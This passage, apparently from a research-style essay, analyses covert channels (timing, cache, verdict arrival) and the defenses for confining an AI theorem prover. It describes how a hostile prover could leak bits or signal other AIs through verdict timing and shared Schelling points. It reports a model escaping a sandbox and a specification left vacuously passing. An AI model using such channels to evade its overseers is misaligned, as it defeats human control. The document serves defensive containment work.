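Both counts eventually grow by the same factor x per millisecond, and the capacity is log₂ of the largest x that satisfies the two equations. Here x is about 1.0336, so the channel can carry 47.6 bits a second.

Tsai and Gligor had published a simpler estimate in 1988:

```
B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2·Tcs)
```

B is the estimated bandwidth, and b is the number of bits per signal, normally one. Ts is the average time the sender takes to set the signal, and Tr is the average time the receiver takes to read it and prepare for the next one. Tcs is the time the computer needs to switch from one program to the other, which it does twice per signal. For the file table, Tr is 12.1 milliseconds, Ts is 3.05 milliseconds and Tcs is 3 milliseconds, so B is 47.3 bits a second, almost the same as the result from Millen's method.

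The simpler estimate assumes that the sender uses zeros and ones equally often, which can be a poor choice when one takes much longer than the other. In Gligor's second example, the receiver learns whether a directory is empty by trying to delete it. A 1 takes about three seconds and a 0 less than half a second. Tsai and Gligor's formula gives 0.572 bits a second. Gligor's guide prints 0.512 for Millen's method, but this must be an error, because a channel's capacity can't be lower than the rate a sender can achieve by using zeros and ones equally often. The value of x printed beside it gives 0.744. A sender can reach this rate by using the slow signal only about a fifth of the time, so the simpler formula underestimates the channel's capacity by almost a quarter.

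Both methods need careful measurements. Gligor advises analysts to assume that there is no noise, that no other programs are running, and that the two parties can coordinate instantly, and to use the fastest operations that could actually send the signal. Shieh's *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (1999) includes a table of timings in which one operation takes 0.4 milliseconds to enlarge a file and 420 milliseconds to shrink it. Only shrinking the file frees disk space that a receiver could notice, so an analyst who used the faster time would greatly overestimate the channel's bandwidth.

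An analyst can also underestimate a leak by treating each channel separately. In one of Shieh's examples, a single attempt to create a file can reveal the state of three system tables. The attempt has four possible results, so it can carry two bits instead of one. Shieh found that noise and load from other users kept measured rates below the estimated maximums. Operators confining a prover should still use the maximums, since they can't count on noise being present when it sends something.

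### A verdict that can arrive at any second

Suppose a verdict-only prover has an hour to work on each statement, and a "yes" leaves the box as soon as the checker accepts a proof. An observer with a clock that shows seconds can distinguish 3,600 arrival times, and silence is one more possible outcome. A prover that finds a proof early can delay submitting it or withhold it, so it can choose among up to 3,601 outcomes and send up to log₂ 3,601, or about 11.8 bits, per statement. If the operators release the result only at the end of the hour, there are two outcomes, and the capacity is one bit.

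A more accurate clock adds less information than one might expect. Timing the answer to the millisecond would let an observer distinguish about 3.6 million possible outcomes in an hour, which is 21.8 bits. Releasing results only on the hour doesn't keep the limit at one bit if a run can last longer than an hour. If each statement gets a day and results can be released every hour, there are 25 possible outcomes, or 4.6 bits. For a one-bit limit, the operators have to wait until the allotted time ends, even if the prover finished long before.

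They also have to start the next run on a fixed schedule. If they have a long queue of statements and start each one as soon as the previous answer arrives, an early answer gives the prover more time to send further signals. The possible durations are then every whole number of seconds from 1 to 3,600, and the solution of Shannon's equation is almost exactly x = 2. The capacity is one bit a second, or 3,600 bits an hour, about 300 times as much as with hourly starts. To reach this limit, the prover would have to answer a statement every two seconds on average, so it would need statements it could prove within seconds. Few interesting conjectures are that easy, but small lemmas from a large formalization might be.

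### Average leaks and worst cases

Capacity is the most a sender could leak, which may be far more than usually leaks. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a guess at a random 64-bit password. The answer is almost certain to be "no", so on average it reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. The program's capacity is one bit, because the answer would reveal that much if "yes" and "no" were equally likely.

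The same difference arises with a prover. OpenAI's model settled about 9% of the problems it received. If an honest prover answered at that rate and nobody could predict which problems it would settle, each answer or silence would carry 0.45 bits on average. A hostile prover able to settle more problems could answer half of them and send a full bit each time.

Even capacity can understate the danger from a short message, because it is a long-run rate. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel whose first signal takes one unit of time, the second two, the third four, and so on. The number of bits per unit of time falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so the capacity is zero. Yet the sender can transmit four bits without error in 15 units. A channel that carried 100 bits at once and then only noise would also have zero capacity. Similarly, a proof that leaves the box once has no meaningful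 rate per second but can deliver a large message.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a "small message criterion", in which operators specify what they will tolerate in terms of a message's length, the time it takes to arrive, and how accurately it gets through. For example, they might tolerate a ten-bit message that takes a week, but not one that takes a second.

Another approach is to measure how much an output helps someone guess a secret. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), argued that Shannon's entropy doesn't give good guarantees here, because a secret can have very high entropy and still be easy to guess. Smith's alternative starts from V, the chance that an attacker's best single guess is right:

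```
min-entropy = log₂(1 / V)

min-entropy leakage = log₂(V after seeing the output / V before)
```

"V after" is an average over the possible outputs. Suppose two faulty programs handle a random 64-bit key. The first always reveals eight bits of the key. The second reveals the whole key with a probability of one in eight, and otherwise reveals nothing. Both leak eight bits on average by Shannon's measure. But an attacker has only a 1 in 2⁵⁶ chance of guessing the key after seeing the first program's output, compared with about a one in eight chance after seeing the second's. The min-entropy leakage is eight bits for the first program and 61 for the second.

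For a channel without noise, capacity and worst-case min-entropy leakage are equal. If an output has M possible values, seeing it can multiply an observer's chance of guessing the secret by at most M. A verdict released on the hour can at most double that chance, and one that can arrive at any second can multiply it by up to 3,601.

With noise, the two measures differ. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) considers a channel that loses some bits, where the receiver knows which ones are missing. If it loses half of them, its capacity is 0.5 bits per use, but its maximal leakage, a worst-case measure based on guessing, is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits. The worst-case figure is higher because it includes lucky guesses, while capacity counts only what the receiver can recover reliably. The paper considers capacity suitable for covert channels, where the sender and receiver cooperate.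 That is reasonable for long messages, but operators worried about a single short message should also consider how likely it is to get through, since the sender may need to succeed only once.

### The official limits

The best-known limits on covert-channel bandwidth come from the Orange Book, a standard for evaluating secure computer systems that the US Department of Defense adopted in 1985. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes rates above 100 bits a second as high and treats channels below one bit a second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that systems be able, wherever possible, to audit the use of channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

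Over a day or a year, these rates add up to more than they suggest:

| Maximum rate | In a day | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second ("high" above this) | 1.08 megabytes | 394 megabytes |
| 1 bit a second (acceptable below this) | 10.8 kilobytes | 3.9 megabytes |
| 0.1 bits a second (auditable above this) | 1.08 kilobytes | 394 kilobytes |
| 11.8 bits an hour (verdict at any second) | 35 bytes | 12.9 kilobytes |
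| 1 bit an hour (verdict on the hour) | 3 bytes | 1.1 kilobytes |

The figure of 100 bits a second was roughly the speed of many computer terminals, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information that fast. The limit of one bit a second was a compromise with performance, since slowing a channel further often slows the computer for everyone. Neither figure was based on an estimate of how much harm a leak could do.

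The bandwidth thresholds were never binding. To earn one of the higher security ratings, a developer had to search for covert channels and determine the maximum bandwidth of each one, but didn't have to get it below a particular number. Millen recalls that the evaluators had only guidelines, which they constantly expanded and revised. By 1999, he found it hard to think of 100 bits a second as high, because shared hardware created nearly unavoidable channels of thousands of bits a second. But even one bit a second would reveal a 512-bit encryption key in less than nine minutes.

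In his 1993 guide (NCSC-TG-030), Gligor restated the guidelines as a policy. Under this policy, developers should try to eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second, and slow any they can't eliminate to one bit per second or less. They should audit any remaining channels faster than 0.1 bits per second and can ignore slower ones. But Gligor admits that no specific policy justified these numbers, and argues that the right limit depends on what the system is protecting.

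Gligor gives two examples of acceptable bandwidth that differ by a factor of five million. A channel of 10,000 bits a second might be acceptable in a system that processes 10,000 satellite images of crops, because an hour's leak would reveal less than 0.2% of the data. A system that creates a new 64-bit key for each eight-hour session would need a limit of about 0.002 bits a second, so that each key expired before it could leak completely.

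The current US standard sets no numeric limit on covert-channel bandwidth. It is a catalog of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for organizations to choose from. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the entry on covert channels, under which an organization looks for possible storage or timing channels and estimates their maximum bandwidth. Optional additions include testing which channels an attacker could exploit, measuring their bandwidth in actual use, and reducing it to a limit that the organization sets. NIST also publishes baselines, which are standard sets of controls for systems at different levels of risk. None of them includes SC-31, not even the one for high-risk systems, so an organization can meet a baseline without looking for covert channels.

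### Why these limits don't suit an AI sender

The capacity formulas apply to any sender, including an AI, but the official limits made sense partly because covert channels were hard to use. The usual sender was a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden purpose that somebody had to plant in the system. Millen explains that it then had to find sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period. A cooperating program had to be running at the same time, and neither program could trigger an alarm.

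A hostile prover would have fewer difficulties. Its operators install it themselves and may run it for months. It doesn't need to find secret data to send a message of its own, and it can choose a message that fits into very few bits. The receiver doesn't have to be running at the same time if the operators publish the verdicts, because anyone can read them later.

Gligor considered processor-scheduling channels of 5 to 300 bits a second less worrying than their speed suggested, because a sender had little control over the scheduling and other programs added noise. This offers little reassurance about an AI that can solve open problems in mathematics, because it could probably design a good error-correcting code to overcome the noise and may have read textbooks on the theory.

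Auditing may also work less well against an AI. It can deter people, who might lose their jobs or go to prison, but an AI may not care about punishment. Finding a leak afterwards helps if the secret was a password, since the operators can change it, but they can't take back an instruction that another AI has already received.

The limits also apply to each channel separately, and the Orange Book didn't require developers to add channels together. If 1,200 agents, about as many as in the incident that METR investigated, each had a separate channel of 0.09 bits a second, every channel would be slow enough to ignore under the 1993 policy. Together they could send 108 bits a second, which is high by the Orange Book's standard.

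A better limit for a boxed prover would be a total number of bits over the system's lifetime, counting every channel and every copy. If the operators of a verdict-only prover have closed the other channels, they can enforce such a limit by stopping after a fixed number of questions.

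## How far bandwidth has been reduced in practice

Engineers have decades of practice at closing covert channels or slowing them until they leak very little. Millen describes one of the simplest defenses, a setting that adds a fixed number of milliseconds to every request a program makes to the operating system. Operators can increase the delay until any channel that relies on those requests is as slow as they like, but this also slows legitimate programs.

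*The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) groups defenses against timing channels by what they change. Some take away the receiver's clock, some stop the sender from affecting when events happen, and some add noise.

### Fuzzy time in the VAX security kernel

In 1991, Hu described fuzzy time, a defense that Digital Equipment Corporation had built into its VAX security kernel. The kernel let virtual machines with different levels of secrecy share a computer, and its designers were aiming for A1, the Orange Book's highest rating. One of its worst covert channels ran through the memory bus, which connects the processors to their shared memory. A confined program could signal by keeping the bus busy or leaving it idle, and a program on another processor could tell which by timing its own requests. This channel could carry more than 1,000 bits a second.

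With fuzzy time, the kernel holds back every event that could serve as a clock, such as a timer signal or the end of a disk operation, and delivers these events in groups at random moments, on average 20 milliseconds apart. It also rounds the time of day to a tenth of a second. The receiver can then take about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. Each processor has its own random clock, so the sender can't tell when the receiver takes a reading.

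Hu put the remaining bandwidth at less than ten bits a second. But Gray explains in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* that this figure came from an attack that Hu's team wrote and timed, so the capacity is at least the rate they achieved, and a cleverer attacker might exceed it. Gray tried to calculate the capacity but found the problem intractable, because a sender can choose from 2¹⁰⁰ patterns in a tenth of a second. In *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, Trostle (1993) predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits a second, or about one bit per tick.

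Fuzzy time took up 5% to 6% of the processor's capacity in benchmarks. Gray found no measurements of its effect on response times, although every disk request had to wait for one tick on the way out and another on the way back. Programs also lost their accurate clock, which could make the system unsuitable for tasks such as controlling machinery. The kernel needed so many random numbers that its designers settled for a lower-quality generator. An attacker who could predict the ticks would get around much of the protection.

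Gray's alternative was to make the processors take turns using the bus some of the time. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit decides whether they compete for the bus as usual or use it in fixed time slots. During fixed slots, one processor's traffic has no effect on another's, so the covert channel's capacity is zero. If a receiver can distinguish 100 levels of traffic, the channel carries just under 700 bits a second when the processors always compete. The rate falls almost linearly to zero as they spend more time taking turns. Reducing it to ten bits a second requires them to take turns about 98.5% of the time. The drawback is that each of n processors then gets at most 1/n of the bus, even when the others aren't using it.

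Proctor and Neumann objected in principle to slowing channels down, arguing that noise delays a leak but doesn't prevent it. Their example is a channel that delivers one bit every 1,000 seconds, with a quarter of the bits wrong. If the answer to a yes-or-no question were sent repeatedly over this channel, a spy could be 99% sure of it in about five hours.

### The Pump

Noise can slow a system less if it depends on how the programs behave. A confined computer can signal through the timing of the acknowledgments it sends for incoming data, and *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) applied this idea to them. The Pump is a trusted buffer between the confined computer and the outside one that sends the data. It stores each message, sends its own acknowledgment, and passes the message on when the confined side is ready.

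If the Pump acknowledged every message immediately, a fast sender could fill the buffer. Each new acknowledgment would then wait until the confined side removed a message, which would reopen the channel. The Pump therefore adds a random delay to each acknowledgment, with an average based on how quickly the confined side has recently accepted messages. The outside computer slows down to match, so the buffer rarely fills. The delay has no fixed maximum, because otherwise the confined side could stall for longer than the maximum and be sure its signal got through.

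Without the Pump, the channel can carry up to one bit in the time an acknowledgment takes. With a buffer that holds n messages, Kang and Moskowitz put the limit at less than 1/n of that rate. If an acknowledgment takes a millisecond, a buffer for 100 messages lowers the limit from 1,000 bits a second to ten. The Pump barely slows honest users, since they would have had to wait for the slower computer anyway. The limit is less certain than a theorem, because Kang and Moskowitz derived it by considering three kinds of attack and relied partly on judgment for the most complicated one.

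The Pump would suit a service that accepts new statements while its prover is working. Operators who load all their statements before the prover starts don't need it, because nothing has to be acknowledged during the run.

### Releasing answers on a predicted schedule

Another approach limits the total leak instead of its rate. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a "mitigator" that wraps a program and delays its outputs. The paper shows that such mitigators can keep the timing leak below any chosen bound, though they slow the program down somewhat.

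A simple mitigator predicts that the program will have an answer ready every second, and releases answers only on that schedule. As long as the prediction holds, an observer learns nothing from the timing. If no answer is ready when one is due, the mitigator doubles the interval to two seconds, and the observer learns when the program fell behind schedule.

Because the interval doubles after every miss, misses soon become rare. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, which leaves room for at most 24 misses. Identifying the second in which a miss occurred takes less than 25 bits, so the timing can reveal fewer than 600 bits in the whole year. A steady channel of one bit a second would carry 31.5 million. In general, the limit grows with the square of the logarithm of the running time:

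```
total timing leak after T seconds  ≤  (log₂ T)²  bits, approximately
```

Predictive mitigation causes long delays for a program that is hard to predict. After ten missed predictions, the mitigator releases an answer only once every 17 minutes. Wei, Harris and colleagues argue that predictive mitigation and fuzzy clocks don't protect general-purpose programs well enough, and that some secrets unpredictably leak much more than others.

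Proof search times are very hard to predict, so a prover would often miss its slots. Releasing the result at a fixed time, the end of the longest permitted run, avoids this because the run has always ended by then.

### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with unusually thorough machine-checked proofs. One of them, from 2013, shows that the kernel's C code satisfies a form of noninterference, which rules out storage channels. *Time Protection* (2018) describes the isolation of programs in memory as a solved problem for this reason, but not their isolation in time.

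Heiser (2018), in *Stop the Leaks!*, listed three areas that the seL4 proofs didn't cover and the team was still working on: the kernel's start-up, privileged hardware state and caches, and computers with several processor cores. Although a program can't read another program's memory, it can therefore still signal through the cache by pushing the other program's data out, which slows that program down.

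Cock and colleagues spent 2,000 hours measuring covert channels on seL4. On one Arm processor, the Exynos4412, the cache channel carried 2,400 bits a second. Dividing the larger cache between programs and emptying the smaller ones at every switch between programs cut this to 25 bits a second, about a hundredth of the original rate. At that rate, the channel could still leak a 1,024-bit encryption key in just over 40 seconds.

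Measuring such a small leak takes care, because random variation can make a closed channel appear to leak slightly. In one test with a divided cache, Cock and colleagues measured 27 bits a second. They calculated that a closed channel would have shown no more than about 15, so the leak was probably real.

Another channel had not been described before. Some recent Arm processors count the instructions they execute, and a program could use this counter to receive 1,100 bits a second. Giving each program its own virtual counter closed the channel. The defenses worked very well on older processors but less well on newer ones, so an operator can't assume that a defense measured on one chip will work as well on another.

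Another of their experiments is encouraging for anyone trying to confine a program they can't rewrite, such as an AI model. The encryption library OpenSSL had a known timing leak. Its developers had changed the code so that it should always take the same time, but the new version still leaked on Arm processors and added 60 microseconds to each reply. Having the operating system hold each reply until a set time gave better protection and added only 10 microseconds.

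### Time protection and new hardware

*Time Protection* proposes that operating systems protect timing as systematically as they already protect memory. The kernel divides whatever hardware it can between programs, including the larger caches, and gives each program its own copy of the kernel. Whenever it switches programs, it erases the hardware state it can't divide. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, because erasing might take longer after some programs than after others.

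In tests, this closed every timing channel the researchers studied and slowed the computer by a small or negligible amount. The tests also showed that x86 processors, the kind in most servers, lacked some of the instructions needed to erase everything, so perfect protection needs help from the manufacturers.

*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) describes hardware support for preventing timing channels on an open-source RISC-V processor core. The most effective of the methods compared was to have the processor erase all of a core's hidden state on command. This reduced performance by about 2% and needed almost no extra hardware. The core was simple and ran instructions in order. Faster processors keep much more hidden state, so they might slow down more.

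Hardware like this also makes it more feasible to prove that timing channels are absent. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) shows how to turn a question about time into one about storage. If a program's running time can depend only on certain hardware state, and no other program can influence that state, no other program can affect its timing. The proof therefore doesn't require a model of exactly how long each instruction takes.

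The full proof for seL4 has been difficult. Sison (2026) reported on its progress in *Where are we with Time Protection?* at the seL4 Summit in September. The team had planned to record every memory address the kernel touches and prove that these addresses always belong to the program that is running. But many of the existing proofs relied on nothing changing at points where the kernel now had to update this record. Adding these updates caused more than 685 breakages, not counting those the team had already fixed.

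The plan starts with programs that can't communicate at all, then moves to a "data diode", which lets information flow in only one direction. A diode would fit a boxed prover well, since statements could enter through it and only the verdict would need a separate exit.

### Proofs about the box itself

Most AI agents run on ordinary software that nobody has verified. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, propose verifying the framework that carries out an agent's actions. They don't try to prove anything about the AI. Their proof treats it as a procedure that could return any action at all, and shows that the framework enforces its policy anyway:

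```
for every action the AI could return, in every state the system can reach:
    policy(state before, action, effect, state after) is true
```

This approach has been applied to PocketFlow, a small framework for AI agents, using Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs. The AI can return four kinds of action. The policy lets it read files only in its own workspace, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the framework in less than three seconds.

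A more capable AI can't get around this guarantee by choosing a cleverer action, because the proof covers every action in the model. But the guarantee assumes that the AI can affect the outside world only through those actions. Moon and Varshney list what the proof doesn't cover, including timing, side channels, interactions between concurrent programs, and hardware or operating system faults. People also have to trust Dafny, the policy and the code that connects the AI to the framework.

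One of Moon and Varshney's tests shows how a proof can succeed without protecting anything. The policy template had no field for a sensitive action the agent could take. When the Claude model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the closest field empty. The rule then held automatically because it had nothing to check, and the specification passed all three quality tests they had designed.

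A policy about permitted actions also doesn't limit how much information those actions carry. If an AI can choose any of four permitted actions at each of 100 steps, and an outsider can see its choices, it can send 200 bits without breaking a rule. Moon and Varshney note that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the interface is, and that a general command shell would make it almost worthless. A verdict-only prover needs only one action, submitting a proof, so its interface is about as narrow as possible.

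Verification can also help with the lower layers of the box. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos escaped from a sandbox after researchers told it to try. In response, Blain (2026), in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, called for formal verification of sandbox code before anyone puts a model inside. Blain's tool, COBALT, looks for arithmetic that can exceed the range of the computer's numbers. For example, a program might calculate how much memory it needs by multiplying the number of items by 16. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result for 2²⁸ items wraps around to zero, so the program reserves too little memory. If the programmer limits the number of items to 2²⁸ − 1, an automatic solver can prove that the multiplication never wraps.

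COBALT found suspect arithmetic in four widely used projects, including two NASA flight-software frameworks and the encryption library wolfSSL, whose developers confirmed and fixed what it found. None of the four was an AI sandbox. Each proof covers only a simplified fragment of code, so it can show only that one kind of mistake is absent from one place. Anthropic hasn't said publicly what kind of flaw Mythos used, so nobody outside the company can say whether COBALT would have caught it.

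### What programs had to stop sharing

The defenses that closed a channel completely did so by ending some kind of sharing:

| Channel | Defense | Result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bus | Fuzzy time | Slowed from over 1,000 bits a second to under 10 in tests | Accurate clocks and some speed |
| Memory bus | Fixed turns at all times | Closed | Use of other processors' spare capacity |
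| Acknowledgments | The Pump | Slowed to less than 1/n of the original limit | Direct contact between the two computers |
| Storage in the seL4 kernel | Design and proof | Closed | Shared memory and shared kernel state |
| Cache on the Exynos4412 | Dividing and erasing | Slowed from 2,400 bits a second to 25 | Shared cache space |
| Instruction counter | A virtual counter for each program | Closed | The shared counter |

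On the Exynos4412, a covert channel survived even after the programs stopped sharing cache space, presumably because they still shared some other part of the chip. This favors running programs on separate computers over separating the parts of one computer one by one.

In 1992, Proctor and Neumann similarly concluded that designers should stop building processors that handle several levels of secrecy, and should instead connect single-level computers through specially designed disk drives and network units. Millen recalls their idea for a disk server with no covert channels. Nobody built it, and Millen thinks this was probably because no potential sponsor wanted to give up the comforting belief that it couldn't be done.

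### Why a prover can wait

These defenses were not widely adopted, largely because people want computers to respond quickly and share resources efficiently. Both matter much less for a prover, since a proof is just as valid a day later and a mathematician who has waited years for an answer can usually wait a few more days.

Operators can reduce the computer's idle time by releasing verdicts in batches. Suppose that 59 statements take a minute each and one takes an hour. Giving every statement an hour would hide these differences, but the whole set would take 60 hours. If the operators instead run the statements one after another inside the box, the work takes just under two hours, and they can release all 60 verdicts together after three hours. With either method, an observer can't tell how long any statement took, and the verdicts can carry at most 60 bits.

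Longer turns on the processor also make each remaining channel slower. In most of their experiments, Cock and colleagues sampled the cache channel 333 times a second, so 2,400 bits a second works out to about seven bits per sample. The sender had 32,768 possible signals, so it could send at most 15 bits per sample. If a prover and another customer's program took turns on the same processor once a day, this method could carry at most 15 bits a day, even without any other defense. Operators could then erase everything and restart the machine at each change, which would be far too slow to do hundreds of times a second.

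Even a prover that uses tools can tolerate some delay. During Claude's run on the Riemann hypothesis, which lasted a day and a half, about 60 copies of the model ran 2,400 shell commands, or roughly 40 each. Holding the result of every command until the next full minute would have added at most about 40 minutes to a typical copy's work. The delay would have hidden small timing differences from the model and from outside servers, but not which papers the model downloaded.

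These defenses matter less for a prover that releases its proofs, because the proof itself can carry more data than the channels they restrict. The channel that remained on the Exynos4412 could carry about 270 kilobytes a day, while the raw text of the Fermat proof takes up hundreds of megabytes.

### The cost of private accelerators

Proctor and Neumann's approach of using separate computers is cheap if the prover is small. A large language model needs many accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of an AI's arithmetic, and these are expensive to leave idle. Providers keep them busy by processing requests from many customers together. An operator who reserves the chips for one prover pays for them even when the prover doesn't use them fully.

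Reserving a group of accelerators for a day at a time would reduce the share of time spent erasing and reloading them. If a model takes up a terabyte and the machine can load ten gigabytes a second, erasing the chips and loading a new model takes a little over 100 seconds, or about 0.1% of a day. But other customers in the building may share the network that connects the chips. Fixed turns on the network, like those Gray proposed for the memory bus, could keep the prover's traffic from affecting theirs, with the same waste of capacity.

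The evidence for accelerators is also weaker. The measurements on the VAX, Arm, x86 and RISC-V machines all concern ordinary processors, and seL4's proofs don't cover the hidden state of a graphics chip. Until somebody measures the equivalent channels on accelerators, operators have good reason to give a prover its own chips and network for the whole run, and to erase everything before anyone else uses them.

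## Whether a small leak means small harm

Even with all of these defenses in place, a verdict-only prover can still send one bit per statement. In discussing strategic confinement, Schroeder de Witt argues that the harm from such a small leak is not necessarily small when an AI chooses what to leak.

### The strategic confinement argument

Schroeder de Witt starts from Lampson's example of the bill and supposes that the service calculates its price with an old proprietary program that is too expensive to rewrite, and that the customer can tell only whether the bill looks roughly right. The customer can't dictate the amount, so masking fails. The only guarantee left is an upper limit on the leak, equal to the number of bits each bill can carry times the number of bills.

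The argument then has three premises:

1. Some capacity remains, so the service can still affect something that its owner sees.
2. The service and its owner can both reason, and they share knowledge about the world, including what would hurt the customer most.
3. Some short fact about the customer, perhaps a single yes or no, would do great damage if the owner learned it.

The second premise is the unusual one. Two people who have to meet in a city but can't contact each other may both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point. If the confidential file is a loan application, the service and its owner can separately work out that the most damaging fact is whether the applicant is likely to default. They don't need to use the channel to agree on a topic, so it has to carry only the answer. Limiting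 the channel to one bit therefore doesn't protect the applicant, even if the file contains millions of bits.

Nothing would make an ordinary program leak the applicant's credit risk rather than some arbitrary part of the file, so security engineers could usually assume, without saying so, that leaking fewer bits does less harm.

Shared knowledge works like a codebook that both sides already have, so the argument resembles one about data compression. Schroeder de Witt accepts the comparison and agrees that the classical limits on capacity remain correct, because they already allow for any code. The new concern is that the sender picks the message for the damage it will do, so a correct limit on bits no longer supports a conclusion about harm.

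How often the second premise holds is an empirical question. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models reliably settled on the same conventions in coordination games. Preliminary work suggests that independent agents do this better when they can refer to shared material, interact repeatedly and have common knowledge. Copies of one model start with much in common.

### When a limit on bits does limit harm

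According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions also holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge for a harmful fact to stand out to both of them.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Ordinary engineering often meets the third condition when the harm depends on leaking many bits. Theft of a language model's weights is an example. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so 4,000 verdicts could give a thief at most one part in two billion of it.

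The condition is much harder to meet when the harm depends on one fact. A yes-or-no fact has an entropy of at most one bit, and often far less. If 1% of people have a certain diagnosis, a particular person's status has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so a one-bit verdict has about twelve times the capacity needed to report it.

Even a capacity below the fact's entropy may not be low enough. Suppose the fact is equally likely to be true or false, and noise reduces the channel's capacity to half a bit. The receiver can't be certain of the answer, but a single noisy signal can be right 89% of the time, which is enough for many purposes. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt gives a stricter and safer requirement, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

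### Short messages in Moskowitz and Kang's database

Security researchers had already noticed parts of this problem. Moskowitz and Kang proposed their small message criterion for this reason, and wanted operators to tighten it for more sensitive information.

An example from the same paper shows why capacity isn't enough. A database keeps copies of an item for several groups of users, and an outsider's update succeeds only if every group accepts it, so a confined user can signal to the outsider by accepting or refusing. The system can add noise by making the other users refuse at random. With 13 other users who each refuse 30% of the time, Moskowitz and Kang's model gives a capacity of about 0.005 bits per attempt, compared with one bit if the others always accept.

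A successful update still proves that the confined user voted to accept, despite the apparent improvement. Suppose the confined user accepts every update if a certain fact is true and refuses every update if it is false. If the fact is true, the outsider will be certain of it after about 103 attempts on average. The noise delays the message without making it less reliable, which may be no protection for a fact that stays sensitive for years. The noise also greatly slows updates for honest users. With all 15 voters refusing at this rate, an update takes an average of 211 attempts.

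The small message criterion measures a message's length, speed and accuracy but not its content, so operators have to judge separately which short messages would matter.

### Weighting a leak by its value

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced a measure that does take account of this. Their g-leakage generalizes Smith's min-entropy leakage, which measures how much an output helps someone guess a whole secret. A receiver may instead benefit from guessing part of the secret, a property of it, or a value close to it. The analyst describes the benefit with a gain function, g:

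```
g(w, x)   = what the receiver gains by taking action w
            when the secret is x

V before  = the expected gain from the best action,
            without seeing the output

V after   = the expected gain from the best action after
            seeing the output, averaged over possible outputs

g-leakage = log₂(V after / V before)
```

If the gain is 1 for guessing the whole secret correctly and 0 otherwise, g-leakage is the same as min-entropy leakage.

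Suppose a firm's confidential file contains 21 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. One is whether the firm's payment software has a certain flaw. A criminal gains $980,000 for guessing this fact correctly and $1,000 for each of the other 20. Without a leak, the criminal has an even chance of guessing each fact correctly and expects to gain $500,000.

| What leaks | Bits | Expected gain | Min-entropy leakage | g-leakage |
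|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the software has the flaw | 1 | $990,000 | 1 | 0.99 |
| The other 20 facts | 20 | $510,000 | 20 | 0.03 |

The last leak contains 20 times as many bits as the one above it, but it is worth only $10,000 to the criminal, compared with $490,000 for the single bit.

In this example, one bit nearly doubled the expected gain, and it could not have more than doubled it. If no action can lose the receiver anything, an output with M possible values can multiply the expected gain by at most M, because each value contributes at most the original expected gain to the new total.

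This limit disappears when acting on a wrong guess would cause a large loss. Suppose an attack on the software earns $1 million if the flaw exists and costs the criminal $1 million if it doesn't, and the chance that it exists is 10%. Without more information, the criminal expects to lose $800,000 by attacking, so it is better to do nothing and gain nothing. Someone who knows whether the flaw exists can attack only when it does, and expects to gain $100,000. This takes less than half a bit of information, but no multiplier can describe the increase because the expected gain started at zero. In such cases analysts can subtract V before from V after instead of dividing, as in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025).

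Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that this research had already separated leakage from harm. But the analyst normally chooses the gain function in advance, while strategic agents can look for whichever fact would do the most damage. An analyst who knows which facts are dangerous can still calculate the worst case with g-leakage, but a capable AI may notice a dangerous fact the analyst left out, just as it may find a channel missing from a designer's list.

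### A verdict-only prover with nothing to betray

The strategic confinement argument applies only if the prover has access to a confidential fact, and a verdict-only prover may not have one. If it receives only a famous conjecture and a public library, its input contains nothing secret. The most valuable secret in the confined system is probably the model's weights, which are far too large to send through verdicts.

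The prover could still send a signal of its own, such as an instruction to other AIs to begin some plan. A single bit is enough if the others are ready to act on it. However, AIs that only need to act at the same moment could choose a date, so the prover's signal would help them only if it depended on something they didn't know. A well-confined prover can't observe outside events, so it can't report them.

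A copy of the same model outside the box would gain even less information. If the run is deterministic and the copy has the inputs and the random seed, it could in principle compute the verdict itself. The boxed prover can therefore send it only information that it could have computed with enough time.

Operators can also limit what a signal triggers. Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems so that harm stays bounded even if confinement fails. This is easy to do for a verdict, because a mathematical result rarely calls for immediate action. Operators can make sure that no program automatically trades, deploys software or spends money in response to a verdict. They can't control every reader of a published answer, though, so this works best when few people or systems receive it.

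### Secrets, later copies and thousands of questions

A small leak can do more harm if the statement contains a secret. Suppose the firm in the earlier example asks a prover to verify that its payment software meets a specification, and plans to publish the verdict. The prover reads the whole program and may find a flaw that the specification doesn't cover. It can then signal to a criminal whether the flaw exists by proving the statement or withholding a proof.

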